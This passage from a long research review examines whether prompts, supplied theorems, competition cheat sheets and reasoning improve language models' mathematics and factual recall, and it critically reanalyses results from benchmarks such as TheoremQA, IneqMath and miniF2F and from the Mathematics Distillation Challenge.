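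The JSON format may be partly to blame. Gunasekara and Ratnayake (2025), in *Effects of structure on reasoning in instance-level Self-Discover*, tested a version of the scaffold on 200 MATH problems, with plans in JSON and in ordinary prose. Switching the plans from JSON to prose raised the score of Llama 3.1 405B from 63.5% to 75.5% and that of Mistral Large from 67.5% to 76.5%. Both gains were larger than the one measured for Self-Discover in GPT-4, although a change of format adds no mathematics.

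Zhou and colleagues also read PaLM 2-L's work on the 200 MATH problems. In 175 cases, a human expert could have solved the problem by following the model's plan. Of the 99 wrong answers, 25 came from a bad plan and 74 from errors in carrying out a good one. One bad plan was for counting the numbers up to 2005 that are multiples of 3 or 4 but not of 12. It added the number of multiples of 3 to the number of multiples of 4, then subtracted the number of multiples of 12 once instead of twice, although they had been counted in both groups.

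Zhou and colleagues describe the 74.7% as calculation errors, which suggests that a calculator would fix them, but their examples include mistakes it would not fix. In one, the model has to count the ways to seat 6 people at a round table with 7 seats, where seatings that differ only by a rotation count as the same. It correctly found 5,040 arrangements before accounting for rotations, but then divided by 6, the number of people, instead of 7, the number of seats. In another, the model counted 6 as a prime number. The share of errors that are purely arithmetic must therefore be lower than 74.7%, and some of the slips in the TheoremQA review may not be purely arithmetic either.

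### Printing the theorem in the prompt

A model can get a question wrong because it doesn't know the theorem, misuses it or makes a slip. Adding the theorem to the prompt helps separate the first cause from the other two. Chen and colleagues tried this on TheoremQA, using descriptions of each theorem that GPT-4 wrote and they corrected. ChatGPT's score rose from 30.2% to 30.8% with chain-of-thought prompting and from 35.6% to 35.8% with program-of-thoughts prompting. Claude v1 rose from 24.9% to 25.4%, and Alpaca from 13.5% to 14.2%. Alpaca's gain was the largest, at about six questions out of 800.

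The result for Alpaca is the most informative, because in the error review most of its failures were attributed to not knowing the theorem. If the missing statement had been the main obstacle, adding it to the prompt should have raised the score considerably. Chen and colleagues suggest that theorems are more abstract and symbolic than ordinary facts, so a model needs more help than a definition before the question. A simpler explanation for ChatGPT's result is that it could probably recite many of these theorems already, and some questions name the theorem they need, as the one on Stokes' theorem does, so the added paragraph gave it little new information.

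Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, tried theorem hints on problems that don't name the theorem. Their dataset, IneqMath, has 200 new olympiad-level test problems written by medallists of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and a larger training set from two textbooks. Each problem asks for either the best constant in an inequality or the correct sign between two expressions. A language model marks the final answer, and four other automatic judges look for flaws in the reasoning, such as generalising from a few examples. A solution counts as fully correct only if it passes all five checks. Grok 3 mini gave the right final answer to 71.5% of the test problems, but only 6.0% of its solutions were fully correct.

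Sheng and colleagues added one or two theorems to the prompt for 40 test problems. They chose the theorems that occurred most often in the training set, whether or not these suited the problem. With these hints, Grok 3 mini and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini produced fewer fully correct solutions, while Google's stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro produced more. Sheng and colleagues think that the weaker models misapplied the theorems or lost track of a better approach. With only 40 problems, each one accounts for 2.5 percentage points, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

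Another experiment, on 200 training problems, gave models the theorems used in the textbook solutions. Every model did better, and o3-mini improved most, by 11 points. The accuracy of final answers improved less. Besides stating a theorem, these hints showed which of the 83 theorems in the collection to use, which can be the hard part of an inequality problem.

One of the examples that Sheng and colleagues print shows how little a correct theorem guarantees. The sides a, b and c of a triangle add up to 3, and o4-mini has to find the largest C for which

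a² + b² + c² + 4abc/3 ≥ C

always holds. Without a hint, it tried a few triangles and settled on 13/3, which is right but unproved. With a theorem about averages in the prompt, it correctly derived that a² + b² + c² is at least 3 and that abc is at most 1. It then concluded that the whole expression is at least 3 + 4/3 = 13/3. This doesn't follow. If abc is at most 1, the last term is at most 4/3, which puts no useful lower limit on the total. The model copied the theorem accurately and then used half of it in the wrong direction.

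Sheng and colleagues nevertheless present this solution as correct and rigorous. They also mark as correct a solution that depends on an algebraic identity that fails when all three variables equal 1, where one side is 1/3 and the other 1/18. Some of the 11-point improvement may therefore reflect solutions that look more like proofs, since a judge that would reject a handful of examples as proof can accept a named theorem and a chain of inequalities.

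### Proofs that a computer checks

Formal proofs avoid this problem. The proof assistant Lean is a program that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language, so a model cannot pass with an argument that merely looks right. Its main library, mathlib, contains more than 285,000 theorems.

*When Does Structured Knowledge Help Neural Theorem Proving?* (Nabi, Vogl and Nabi, 2026) measures how much it helps to give a model relevant theorems before it attempts a proof. It compares four kinds of prompt on miniF2F, a set of 488 competition problems in Lean. The first had no added context. The second included theorems and definitions from a network of 364 basic results, with notes on how they relate to one another. The third included entries from mathlib that matched search terms for the problem, and the fourth included both. Each model had 32 attempts, and after each failure it received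 Lean's error messages and revised its proof.

The general-purpose models were Qwen3 with 8 and 32 billion parameters. Each has a Goedel-Prover-V2 counterpart, made by finetuning the same Qwen3 model on Lean proofs. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Model | No context | Network | Library search | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 6.8 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 7.4 |
| Goedel 8B | 42.0 | 44.9 | 41.8 | 42.0 |
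| Qwen3 32B | 12.7 | 9.8 | 12.7 | 9.4 |
| Goedel 32B | 48.6 | 48.0 | 48.2 | 42.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.8 | 73.4 | 73.6 | 75.0 |

No added context improved any model by more than 3 points, while finetuning on Lean proofs added 33 to 38 points whatever the prompt contained. The network of theorems raised the small Goedel model's score and lowered the large Qwen3 model's, both by statistically significant amounts. Some of the large Goedel model's losses occurred because the added text made 28 prompts in the combined condition too long for its context window, and Nabi and colleagues counted those problems as failures. Without those problems, its score in that condition would be 45.2%, still below its score with no context.

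The comparison with finetuning shows that practice helps, but not what the model learned from it. A finetuned model has seen many examples of Lean's syntax, the names of library theorems and how proofs fit together, and any of these could account for the difference of 33 to 38 points. The test is also weak evidence about university theorems, because competition problems rarely depend on them. The library search only matched names, so a better search method might have found more useful theorems.

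The averages also don't show some effects of context. Models solved some problems with each kind of prompt that they missed with the others. The small Goedel model solved 205 problems with no context and 241 with at least one of the four prompts. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 the figures were 365 and 388. To rule out an advantage from extra attempts, Nabi and colleagues also compared 32 attempts without context to 8 attempts with each of the four prompts. Every model still solved more problems with the four prompts combined, by 27 for the small Goedel model and 5 for Claude. Part of this advantage may come from starting afresh four times, since within a run the model keeps revising its previous attempt.

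*TheoremBench* (Pham, Karimov and colleagues, 2026) gave models much more specific help. It tested small Lean provers on well-known theorems from an existing list of 100, using two versions of each. The plain version states only the theorem. The other adds earlier results that the human-written proof relies on, which the model may assume without proof.

One of their examples comes from group theory. For a finite group G and a prime p, a Sylow p-subgroup P is a subgroup whose size is the highest power of p that divides the size of G. The task is to prove that the number of such subgroups divides |G|/|P|. The added assumption says that this number equals |G|/|N|, where N is a particular subgroup containing P. The rest takes one line:

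|G|/|P| = |G|/|N| × |N|/|P|,

and both factors on the right are whole numbers.

The table shows the percentage of theorems for which at least one of 64 attempts succeeded (pass@64), for theorems that appear in both versions.

| Model | Theorem only | With earlier results |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 7B | 5.3 | 26.3 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 8B | 5.3 | 12.3 |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill 8B | 5.3 | 7.0 |
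| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The percentages fit a set of 57 theorems, which would mean that DeepSeek improved from 3 theorems to 15 and Kimina by only one. Pham and colleagues conclude that extra premises help only models that can use them. Goedel-Prover-SFT, the only one of the four models that did not improve, is also the only one that isn't a reasoning model. But even DeepSeek failed on nearly three quarters of the theorems when given the relevant earlier results.

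These improvements are larger than those in the other experiments partly because a premise from the human proof shows the model how to break up the problem, and the model doesn't have to prove that premise. In the Sylow example, little work remains after that.

### Knowing a theorem and using it

In these experiments, added text tended to help more when it revealed more of the solution. A description of a theorem added less than a point on TheoremQA, the right theorem for an inequality added as many as 11 points, and the intermediate results of a proof added as many as 21. Yu and colleagues' hints for the AIME, which set out the main idea of each solution, raised the number of problems Qwen-14B solved from 19 to 72 out of 90. The pattern is only suggestive because the tests, models and scoring differ so much.

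If this is right, the statement of a theorem is only a small part of what a solver needs. The model also has to recognise that the theorem applies, match the objects in the question to the symbols in the statement, and get the direction of any inequality right. People learn these skills by working through many examples, and finetuning on proofs gives a model something similar. Putting a theorem in the prompt can supply missing information, but the model may still lack the skill to use it. That would explain why supplying theorems did so little for Alpaca and Goedel-Prover-SFT.

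These experiments don't show that missing theorems never matter. TheoremQA draws on well-known theorems that probably appear many times in a large model's training data, and Alpaca may have been too weak to benefit from any hint. Hints would be most likely to help with obscure definitions that a strong model hasn't memorized but could easily apply, and none of the experiments tested such cases separately.

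Training helps most with the task it targets. Kim, Han and Hwang (2026), in *Benchmarking Testing in Automated Theorem Proving*, asked 18 models to turn a description in ordinary language into a formal Lean theorem. They counted a theorem as correct only if the later theorems that depend on it still passed Lean's checks. Goedel-Prover-V2 8B, which specialises in proofs, scored 24.5%, about the same as the general-purpose Llama 3.1 8B (24.8%). Adding either a proof in ordinary language or the dependent theorems to the prompt helped little, but adding both raised the score of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model, by 4.9 points. Adding two worked examples did not consistently help on the harder problems.

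### Scores in 2026

Most of the models in these experiments are far behind the best current ones, and several of the benchmarks have become easy. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40% on MATH through size alone, and argued that new algorithms would be needed instead. Two years later, the best published score was around 50%. Nabi and colleagues say that Leanstral 1.5, a 2026 system that writes and revises Lean code, has saturated miniF2F.

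The sharpest rise is on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI. When its most difficult part, Tier 4, launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last remaining problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI reported that month in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The later score is for a revised version of Tier 4, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but the revision is very unlikely to explain a difference of more than 90 points.

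Nabi and colleagues attribute the rising scores of specialised formal provers to finetuning, reinforcement learning and search through possible proofs. They attribute the strength of other recent systems to elaborate software that alternates between informal reasoning and checks in Lean. Both explanations involve more than a better prompt. Nabi and colleagues also say that hardly any study in this line of work isolates the effect of supplying a model with knowledge.

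The FrontierMath scores don't answer that question either, because they come from different models, which may differ in stored knowledge, reasoning skill and test-time compute. The rise in scores shows that the low scores of 2025 were not a lasting limit on language models, but not whether a prompt could have raised the 2025 models' scores. On Tier 4, a scaffold could add at most 2.4 points to the newest model's score.

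## A competition to write the best short prompt for one algebra task

In March 2026 the mathematicians Terence Tao and Damek Davis invited anyone to write a prompt for a single kind of algebra question. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics Distillation Challenge*, compares the prompt to the one sheet of notes that a student may take into an exam. Entries could be at most 10 kilobytes. The SAIR Foundation, whose board includes Tao, hosted the competition and ran every entry on the same three models, without tools. The first stage closed on 20 April.

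The idea for the competition came partly from Honda, Murakami and Zhang (2025). In *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet*, a language model condenses many worked examples into a short sheet that replaces them in the prompt. In the competition, people wrote the sheet instead, as Saha (2026), one of the entrants, explains in *Birkhoff in 8.7 KB*.

### Does one equation imply another?

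A magma is a set with an operation that combines any two of its elements into an element of the same set. *The Equational Theories Project* writes the operation as ◇. The operation need not obey any familiar rule, so a ◇ b may differ from b ◇ a. A law is an equation that holds whichever elements replace its letters. Each competition question gives two laws, and the task is to decide whether every magma that satisfies the first also satisfies the second.

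For example, x = x ◇ y implies x = x ◇ x, because the first law holds for every y, including y = x. The converse fails because if a ◇ b is always b, then x = x ◇ x holds, but x = x ◇ y would mean x = y, which is false for some x and y in any set with at least two elements.

A slightly harder question is whether x = x ◇ (x ◇ y) implies x = (x ◇ ((x ◇ x) ◇ x)) ◇ x. Setting y = x gives x = x ◇ (x ◇ x). Setting y = x ◇ x gives x = x ◇ (x ◇ (x ◇ x)), which simplifies to x = x ◇ x by the previous result. Repeatedly replacing x ◇ x with x then reduces the right side of the second equation to x, so the answer is "true".

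Tao gives an example that takes more ingenuity, in which x ◇ (y ◇ z) = (z ◇ w) ◇ w does not imply x ◇ (y ◇ x) = (x ◇ y) ◇ z. One counterexample has five elements a, b, c, d and e, with a ◇ a = d, d ◇ b = e, and every other combination equal to c. Both sides of the first law always equal c. In the second law, x = y = a and z = b give c on the left and e on the right. No magma with fewer than five elements refutes this implication.

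The questions are self-contained, since the rules fit in a few sentences. A model may lack a method or a stock of useful counterexamples, and a short prompt can supply both.

The sheet is too small to hold all the answers. The questions come from *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), which covered 4,694 laws and therefore 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 implications. Ten kilobytes hold about 80,000 bits, or one for every 275 implications. If the answers were independent coin tosses, the best possible sheet could raise the accuracy of a model with no relevant knowledge from 50% to only about 53.5% on questions drawn at random. A sheet has to exploit regularities in the answers to do better.

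### Finite proofs and infinite counterexamples

*Rózsa* (Kissas, 2026) explains that, by Birkhoff's completeness theorem, one law implies another exactly when a finite chain of substitutions and replacements leads from the first to the second. A program that tries all possible chains will therefore eventually confirm any true implication, but it may run forever on a false one. *Less Is More* (Cázares, 2026), a study of the author's own entries, gets this backwards in claiming that every false implication has a small finite counterexample and that no complete method exists for confirming the true ones.

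Some false implications have only infinite counterexamples, so no search through finite tables will refute them. Consider the laws

x ◇ y = (z ◇ (x ◇ y)) ◇ z and x ◇ y = z ◇ ((x ◇ y) ◇ z).

Under the first law, combining a product with z on the left and then on the right gives back the original product. The second law reverses the order of the two steps. On a finite set, the first law implies the second. Because the right step undoes the left one, the left step never sends two different products to the same result. With finitely many products, it must therefore rearrange them, so the two steps cancel in either order.

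On an infinite set, however, the first law can hold while the second fails. The counterexample relies on the fact that doubling an integer and then halving it always returns the original integer, but halving first fails for odd numbers. It consists of the integers with a ◇ b = −a − b and one new element w, where w ◇ a = 2a, a ◇ w is a/2 for even a and 0 for odd a, and w ◇ w = 0. The first law holds. The second fails when the product is 1 and z is w, because 1 ◇ w = 0 and w ◇ 0 = 0. Cázares later helped write a solver that uses infinite structures for such cases, which Ma, Zhang and Cázares (2026) describe in *A Certificate-Producing Cascade for Equational Implication*.

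### Official scores

The three models were GPT-OSS 120B from OpenAI, Llama 3.3 70B from Meta and Gemma 4 31B from Google. SAIR published a "normal" set of 1,000 practice questions and three harder sets, hard1 (69 questions), hard2 (200) and hard3 (400). About half of the implications are true in every practice set except hard1. The final scores came from separate, private questions.

Tao reported at the launch that cheap models did about as well as chance without a sheet and reached 55–60% with a good one. According to Cázares, the official baseline for GPT-OSS on hard3 was 56.3%. The model leaned heavily towards answering "true", and in the official test on hard questions it correctly labelled 89.2% of the true implications but only 26.5% of the false ones. On normal questions it got about 92% right without a sheet, which left little room for improvement.

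The final leaderboard ranked 1,061 participants by their sheets' average accuracy over all three models and three levels of difficulty. Saha's sheet came 85th, with 57.7%, and 13th on the leaderboard for GPT-OSS alone, with 67.2%. So across the three models, even a sheet in the top tenth was only modestly better than guessing. Tao (2026) was more positive in June, writing in *Modular Arithmetic Challenge* that the first stage had produced several effective sheets with reasonable accuracy.

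### More than forty prompts by one entrant

Cázares wrote more than 40 versions of a sheet in five weeks and ran them himself. The table shows how GPT-OSS did on hard3 with some of them. The full runs cover all 400 questions, while the others cover only 50, so their accuracies can easily be ten points off.

| Sheet | Bytes | True implications recognised (%) | False implications recognised (%) | Accuracy (%) | Questions |
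|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 82.6 | 38.0 | 59.75 | 400 |
| Three short hints | 289 | 91.7 | 34.6 | 62.0 | 50 |
| Strong lean towards "false" | 1,205 | 50.0 | 88.5 | 70.0 | 50 |
| AN38 | 1,776 | 78.5 | 65.4 | 71.8 | 400 |
| AN45c | 2,252 | 95.9 | 63.4 | 79.25 | 400 |
| Longest table of counterexamples | 4,878 | not given | not given | 54.0 | 50 |

AN38 and AN45c both contain tables of small magmas to try as counterexamples, and a test for laws that force all elements to be equal. A law such as x = (y ◇ (z ◇ w)) ◇ (u ◇ v) does this, because x can be anything while the right-hand side stays the same. Only a magma with one element can satisfy it, and every law holds there, so it implies every other law. SAIR's *Mathematics Distillation Challenge*, the guide to the second stage, includes a question of this kind as an example.

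AN38 puts the test after the tables, and AN45c puts it before them. Cázares credits the new order with the improvement from 71.8% to 79.25%, but AN45c is also 476 bytes longer, so the order isn't the only thing that changed. He also states the test too broadly, as a check for a letter that appears exactly once on one side of the law. The law x = x ◇ y passes that check, but it doesn't force all elements to be equal, since a ◇ b = a satisfies it on any set.

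On the official test, AN45c scored 55.5% on hard3 and AN38 scored 65.3%. Cázares reports a loss of 4.3 points and a gain of 5.6, but he measured them against his own run without a sheet, which scored 59.75%. Against the official baseline of 56.3%, AN45c was 0.8 points lower and AN38 was 9.0 points higher.

He attributes the drop from 79.25% to 55.5% to a difference in the questions, which is doubtful because both scores are for hard3. He describes the official test as a sample of 20 questions, but a score on 20 questions has to be a multiple of 5%, and all the official hard3 scores he lists fit 400 questions, the size of the public set. If the questions were the same, the set-up must have caused the drop. The official run used a different hosting company and allowed answers twice as long.

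The official accuracy and F1 score (explained below) also imply that GPT-OSS recognised about 80% of the true implications and 32% of the false ones with AN45c. Those rates are close to the ones in Cázares's run with no sheet. In one of Cázares's early runs, a software fault kept the two equations from reaching the model, and the score was 56%. A similar fault could explain the official result, but nothing confirms it.

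Even on Cázares's own runs, the 79.25% is probably a little high, because he used small samples, many from hard3, to choose which sheets to develop and then reported the best sheet's score on hard3.

### Nine structures in place of free reasoning

Saha tried to remove the model's freedom to argue. His sheet lists nine magmas, each with a simple rule for deciding whether it satisfies a given law. For a ◇ b = a, both sides of the law must begin with the same letter. For a ◇ b = b, they must end with the same letter. For integer addition, every letter must occur equally often on both sides. The other six are an operation that always gives the same result, addition modulo 2 and modulo 3, and three variants modulo 3.

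The model has to write out features of each equation, such as its first and last letters, and then check the nine rules in turn. If one of the magmas satisfies the first law but not the second, the answer is "false", and otherwise it is "true". For example, with the pair x = x ◇ x and x = x ◇ y, the magma a ◇ b = b satisfies the first law but not the second, so the procedure correctly gives "false".

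If the model makes no mistakes, every "false" answer is proved, but a "true" answer is only a guess because a counterexample may exist outside the list. In Tao's question, the only one of the nine magmas that satisfies the first law is the one whose operation always gives the same result, and it also satisfies the second. The procedure therefore gives "true", although the five-element magma shows that the implication is false.

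The table shows the three models' official accuracy and F1 scores with this sheet. F1 is high only if a model finds most of the true implications and rarely answers "true" for a false one.

| Model | Normal | Hard | Extra hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 77.8 / 81.7 | 74.0 / 79.3 | 49.7 / 66.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61.0 / 63.1 | 56.5 / 61.6 | 31.7 / 41.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.0 / 13.3 | 51.0 / 16.5 | 65.8 / 48.4 |

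Answering "true" to every question in a balanced set gives an accuracy of 50% and an F1 of 66.7%. GPT-OSS got almost exactly these scores on the extra-hard questions. Presumably none of the nine magmas refuted the false implications in that set, so the model answered "true" by default nearly every time.

Saha was most struck by Gemma, the smallest model, which beat GPT-OSS by 16 points on the extra-hard questions. He suggests that small models follow a strict procedure while larger ones second-guess it. He also attributes Gemma's low F1 on the other sets to too many "true" answers, but the scores suggest too few. Assuming that half of the implications are true, a model that mostly answered "true" would have an F1 near 67%. Gemma's accuracy of 52.0% and F1 of 13.3% on the normal questions mean that it answered "true" to only about 5% of them. On the extra-hard set it answered "true" to about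 16%. Gemma's best result may therefore come more from a tendency to answer "false" than from careful use of the sheet.

The sheet may even have hurt GPT-OSS on easier questions. It scored 77.8% on the official normal set with Saha's sheet, whereas Cázares reports about 92% for the same model on the public normal set without one. The comparison is rough because the questions were different, but a model that can already find its own counterexamples could do worse when it must use only nine.

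Saha also ran his sheet on a model with 7 billion parameters, which got 56% of 50 questions right. He concludes that the sheet contributes more than the model. That conclusion is too strong, since guessing could easily get 56% on 50 yes-or-no questions. One of the model's mistakes was on the implication from x = x ◇ (x ◇ y) derived earlier. It wrongly claimed to refute the implication because it recorded that an operation with a constant result satisfies the first law, even though the prompt contained the rule that would have prevented this error.

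### Sheets that worked on one set of questions

Thirteen public entries had official GPT-OSS scores on both hard2 and hard3. The table shows eight of them, with the names their writers gave them.

| Sheet | hard2 (%) | hard3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 98_hard200 | 99.0 | 56.3 |
| traditional_ml | 89.0 | 61.3 |
| bank_lookup_v8 | 83.0 | 70.8 |
| distilled-rules-12 | 80.0 | 59.0 |
| Test 8 (Saha) | 60.0 | 71.0 |
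| hard3_overfitted | 51.0 | 81.3 |
| AN45c (Cázares) | 48.0 | 55.5 |
| AN38 (Cázares) | 41.0 | 65.3 |

The sheet that got 99.0% on hard2 got 56.3% on hard3, the same score as GPT-OSS with no sheet. The sheet looks like a list of hard2 answers, or a rule fitted so closely to hard2 that it amounts to one. Hard2 has 100 true implications, so a 10-kilobyte sheet has about 100 bytes for each, enough to write down both equations. Only bank_lookup_v8 scored above 65% on both sets.

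Cázares had the same problem with one of his earlier sheets. It included a rule to answer "false" whenever an equation showed a certain pattern of repetition, and it scored 78.3% on hard1. But always answering "false" would have scored 65%, the share of hard1's implications that are false. On a balanced sample from hard2, the rule wrongly rejected 51% of the true implications, and the score fell to 60.0%. With the same sheet, Llama answered "false" to everything.

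### Mathematics, bias or lookup

Because the baseline leans towards "true", telling the model to answer "false" more often is an easy way to improve the score. The model loses some correct "true" answers but gains more correct "false" ones. Such a shift raises one of the two recognition rates in Cázares's table and lowers the other, as most of his sheets did. The three short hints raised the rate for true implications by 9 points and lowered the rate for false ones by 3. AN38 moved the model towards "false", but it gained 27 points on false implications and lost only 4 on true ones, so it did more than shift the bias.

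AN45c raised both rates by a wide margin in Cázares's own run. A better balance alone can't do that, so the sheet must have helped GPT-OSS to tell true implications from false ones. The most likely reason is the mathematics in its collapse test and counterexample tables. But the official run didn't reproduce the gain, so AN38 is the safer example, with a 9-point gain on hard3, although its 41.0% on hard2 was below the 50% expected from random guessing.

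Some sheets clearly did not depend on algebra. The sheet distilled-rules-12 told the model to count five features of the first equation, such as its number of variables, and then follow a decision tree. It scored 80.0% on hard2. Cázares concludes that the models behave like classifiers that match patterns in the equations instead of proving anything, which fits this sheet and the sheets tuned to one set. His own attempts to give GPT-OSS more theory mostly did worse than no sheet. On the same 50 questions, the model scored 58% with a sheet about the tree structure of expressions, 60% with one about quantities that an operation preserves, and 68% without a sheet, a difference of four or five questions.

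In contrast, Cázares mentions an unpublished result from an entrant called McKenna, who reported about 70% on all three models with a single sheet grounded in theory. If that result held up on new questions, it would be the competition's best evidence that a prompt can supply mathematics that different models can use.

The sheets supplement the model's stored knowledge with information from outside it. A list of counterexamples is knowledge in the same sense as a theorem printed above a question, and it comes with a fixed procedure for using it. GPT-OSS and the other models still had to carry out the procedure in text, without a program to check their work, and they often made mistakes.

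### The single-prompt ceiling

Cázares describes a single-prompt ceiling of about 71–79% for GPT-OSS on hard3. He means a range where further changes to the prompt bring only unstable gains, not an absolute limit. His evidence is that none of his variants did better in a full run, and that combining two good sheets, one strong on false implications and the other on true ones, gave roughly the average of their results. The combined sheet, AN38, scored between them on both kinds of implication.

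That last result comes from 50 questions. In the full run, AN38 recognised 78.5% of the true implications and 65.4% of the false ones, almost the same as one of its two parents (79.2% and 65.4%), so the pattern of averaging did not appear in the larger sample.

The better of his explanations for the ceiling is that long rule systems overload the models. The longest sheet did worst on GPT-OSS, and Llama stopped recognising any true implications once a sheet passed about 2 kilobytes. He also blames the undecidability of true implications, but that means only that no single program can settle every possible question of this kind. The Equational Theories Project has already settled all the implications among its 4,694 laws, and many of them have short solutions.

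Some of the apparent ceiling comes from the token limit. With the prompt AN45c and a limit of 2,048 tokens, Gemma got 50% of 20 questions right, because it ran out of room while searching for counterexamples and answered "true" every time. With the same prompt and a limit of 8,192 tokens, it got 85%, so the gain came from test-time compute.

The ceiling also depends on the model. A Gemini model scored 90.2% on the hard questions with no sheet. Cázares takes this to mean that stronger models have learned a kind of algebraic reasoning that a prompt can't give weaker ones. The competition doesn't settle this, because more than 1,000 people searched for better prompts and one person's search covers only a small part of the possibilities. But the failures on unfamiliar sets make it unlikely that a sheet of this size could bring GPT-OSS anywhere near 90% on new hard questions.

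### Stage 2 with code and Lean proofs

In the second stage, entrants submitted a Python program of up to 500 kilobytes instead of a prompt. The program could run its own searches and call a language model, and it had up to an hour for each question in the main format. SAIR no longer accepted a bare "true" or "false" and required either a proof of the implication or a counterexample, in a form that Lean could check.

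The results were far better. Kissas's program solved 199 of the 200 questions in the official main evaluation and came sixth. The program by Ma and colleagues produced accepted proofs or counterexamples for all 1,889 public practice questions without calling a language model. These programs use exhaustive and guided search, a part of the task that the Stage 1 models had to do themselves, one token at a time.

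## Whether reasoning brings out facts the model already stores

A model that gets a factual question wrong may not have the fact in its weights, or may have it and fail to produce it. A scaffold might help in the second case but not in the first. Researchers have mostly studied the difference with trivia questions, which need little or no working, so any gain from reasoning probably comes from better recall.

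### Stored facts that a model cannot recall

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To find out whether a model stores a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the point where the fact appears. The model then either completed the sentence or answered a question about the fact. They counted the fact as stored if more than half of the model's answers to either task were right.

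The recall test leaves out the article. It has four questions, two about where Oasis played first and two about which band played first at the Boardwalk. A model passes only if it gets more than half of its answers to each question right.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed the recall test on roughly a quarter to a third of all the facts without reasoning, and on 11–12% with it. Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of the pages and 99.5% from the most-visited fifth. But without reasoning it recalled only 63.3% of the rare facts it stored, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones.

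The two tests are not equally strict, which exaggerates the gap. A model has to pass only one of two tasks to show that it stores a fact, but it has to pass all four questions to show that it can recall the fact. If it had an independent 90% chance of passing each question, it would pass all four only 66% of the time. Still, scoring doesn't explain the whole gap. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it stored on questions in the same direction as the Wikipedia sentence, compared with 74% on questions in the opposite direction.

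With reasoning switched on, the reasoning models recovered 40–65% of the facts they stored but could not recall directly, compared with only 5–20% of the facts they did not seem to store. They probably recovered these by inference or lucky guesses, or because the storage test had missed them. This is good evidence that reasoning mainly brings out facts the models already store.

Calderon and colleagues warn that Wikipedia covers relatively prominent facts. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, found much larger gaps with more obscure questions. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name a computer scientist's subfield and one real piece of their work when the scientist had 10 to 50 citations.

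### What reasoning adds to recall

Reasoning helps with questions like the one about Oasis, which is odd because there is nothing to work out. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why, using three models whose reasoning can be switched on and off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. They tested the models on 1,000 hard factual questions from SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 questions from EntityQuestions, which fills in templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?"

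They sampled 100 answers to each question in each mode and measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. Large values of k help show whether reasoning makes new answers reachable or only raises the probability of answers the model could already reach. For example, an answer that a model gives on 5% of its attempts has a 99.4% chance of appearing at least once in 100 attempts. If reasoning raised that 5% to 50%, single-attempt accuracy would rise tenfold, but pass@100 would hardly change. Reasoning raised pass@k in all three models on both sets, and the gap often widened as k grew. Some correct answers were therefore so unlikely without reasoning that 100 attempts often missed them.

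Breaking complicated questions into parts doesn't explain the gain. About 90% of the SimpleQA Verified questions need only one fact, and reasoning did not help more on the others, though there were too few of them for a precise comparison.

Gekhman and colleagues found two other explanations, which they tested on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first is extra computation. They replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, and had the model answer again. This filler raised the model's single-attempt score on SimpleQA Verified from 20.6% with reasoning off to 26.2%, and its score on EntityQuestions from 45.7% to 55.4%. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the length of the filler matters, not just whether the model is in reasoning mode. On SimpleQA Verified, more filler helped up to about 2,048 tokens, after which performance declined.

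With its real reasoning, the model scored 27.9% and 56.9% on nearly the same questions, so meaningless filler recovered surprisingly much of the gain on a single attempt, more than half of it. It fell further behind when the model had many attempts. In the experiments by Wei and colleagues and by He and colleagues, filler did not help with arithmetic or chains of rotations, where each step needs the result of the one before, but recalling a single fact doesn't involve such a chain. Gemini is also a reasoning model, and its training may have taught it to use the extra tokens for computation that does not appear in the text.

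The second explanation is that recalling related facts leads the model to the answer. Gekhman and colleagues listed the facts in the model's reasoning and removed any that repeated the question or gave away the answer. They then switched reasoning off and put the list in the prompt. The lists recovered most of the gain in pass@k and did considerably better than filler of similar length. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model answered "Jitari Malla" without reasoning. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. Given the facts from that reasoning except the one that identified the tenth king, it again answered correctly. With filler of the same length, it named the seventh king.

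The facts came from the model itself, so this does not break the data-processing bound, under which reasoning cannot add information that the weights lack.

Facts that the model makes up can also lead it to wrong answers. Gekhman and colleagues checked every fact in the reasoning with a search engine. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of the answers were right when all the facts in the reasoning were right, and 26.4% when at least one was wrong. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Much of this difference arises because hard questions produce both invented facts and wrong answers. When they compared attempts at the same question, the gap was much smaller but did not disappear, so invented facts probably cause some of the wrong answers.

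### Why longer reasoning soon stops helping

Zhao and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They tested 14 reasoning models on three closed-book tests, with no documents or search engine: 800 questions from SimpleQA, 600 from FACTS Parametric, which resemble real search queries, and 824 from FRAMES, which combine several facts, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died.

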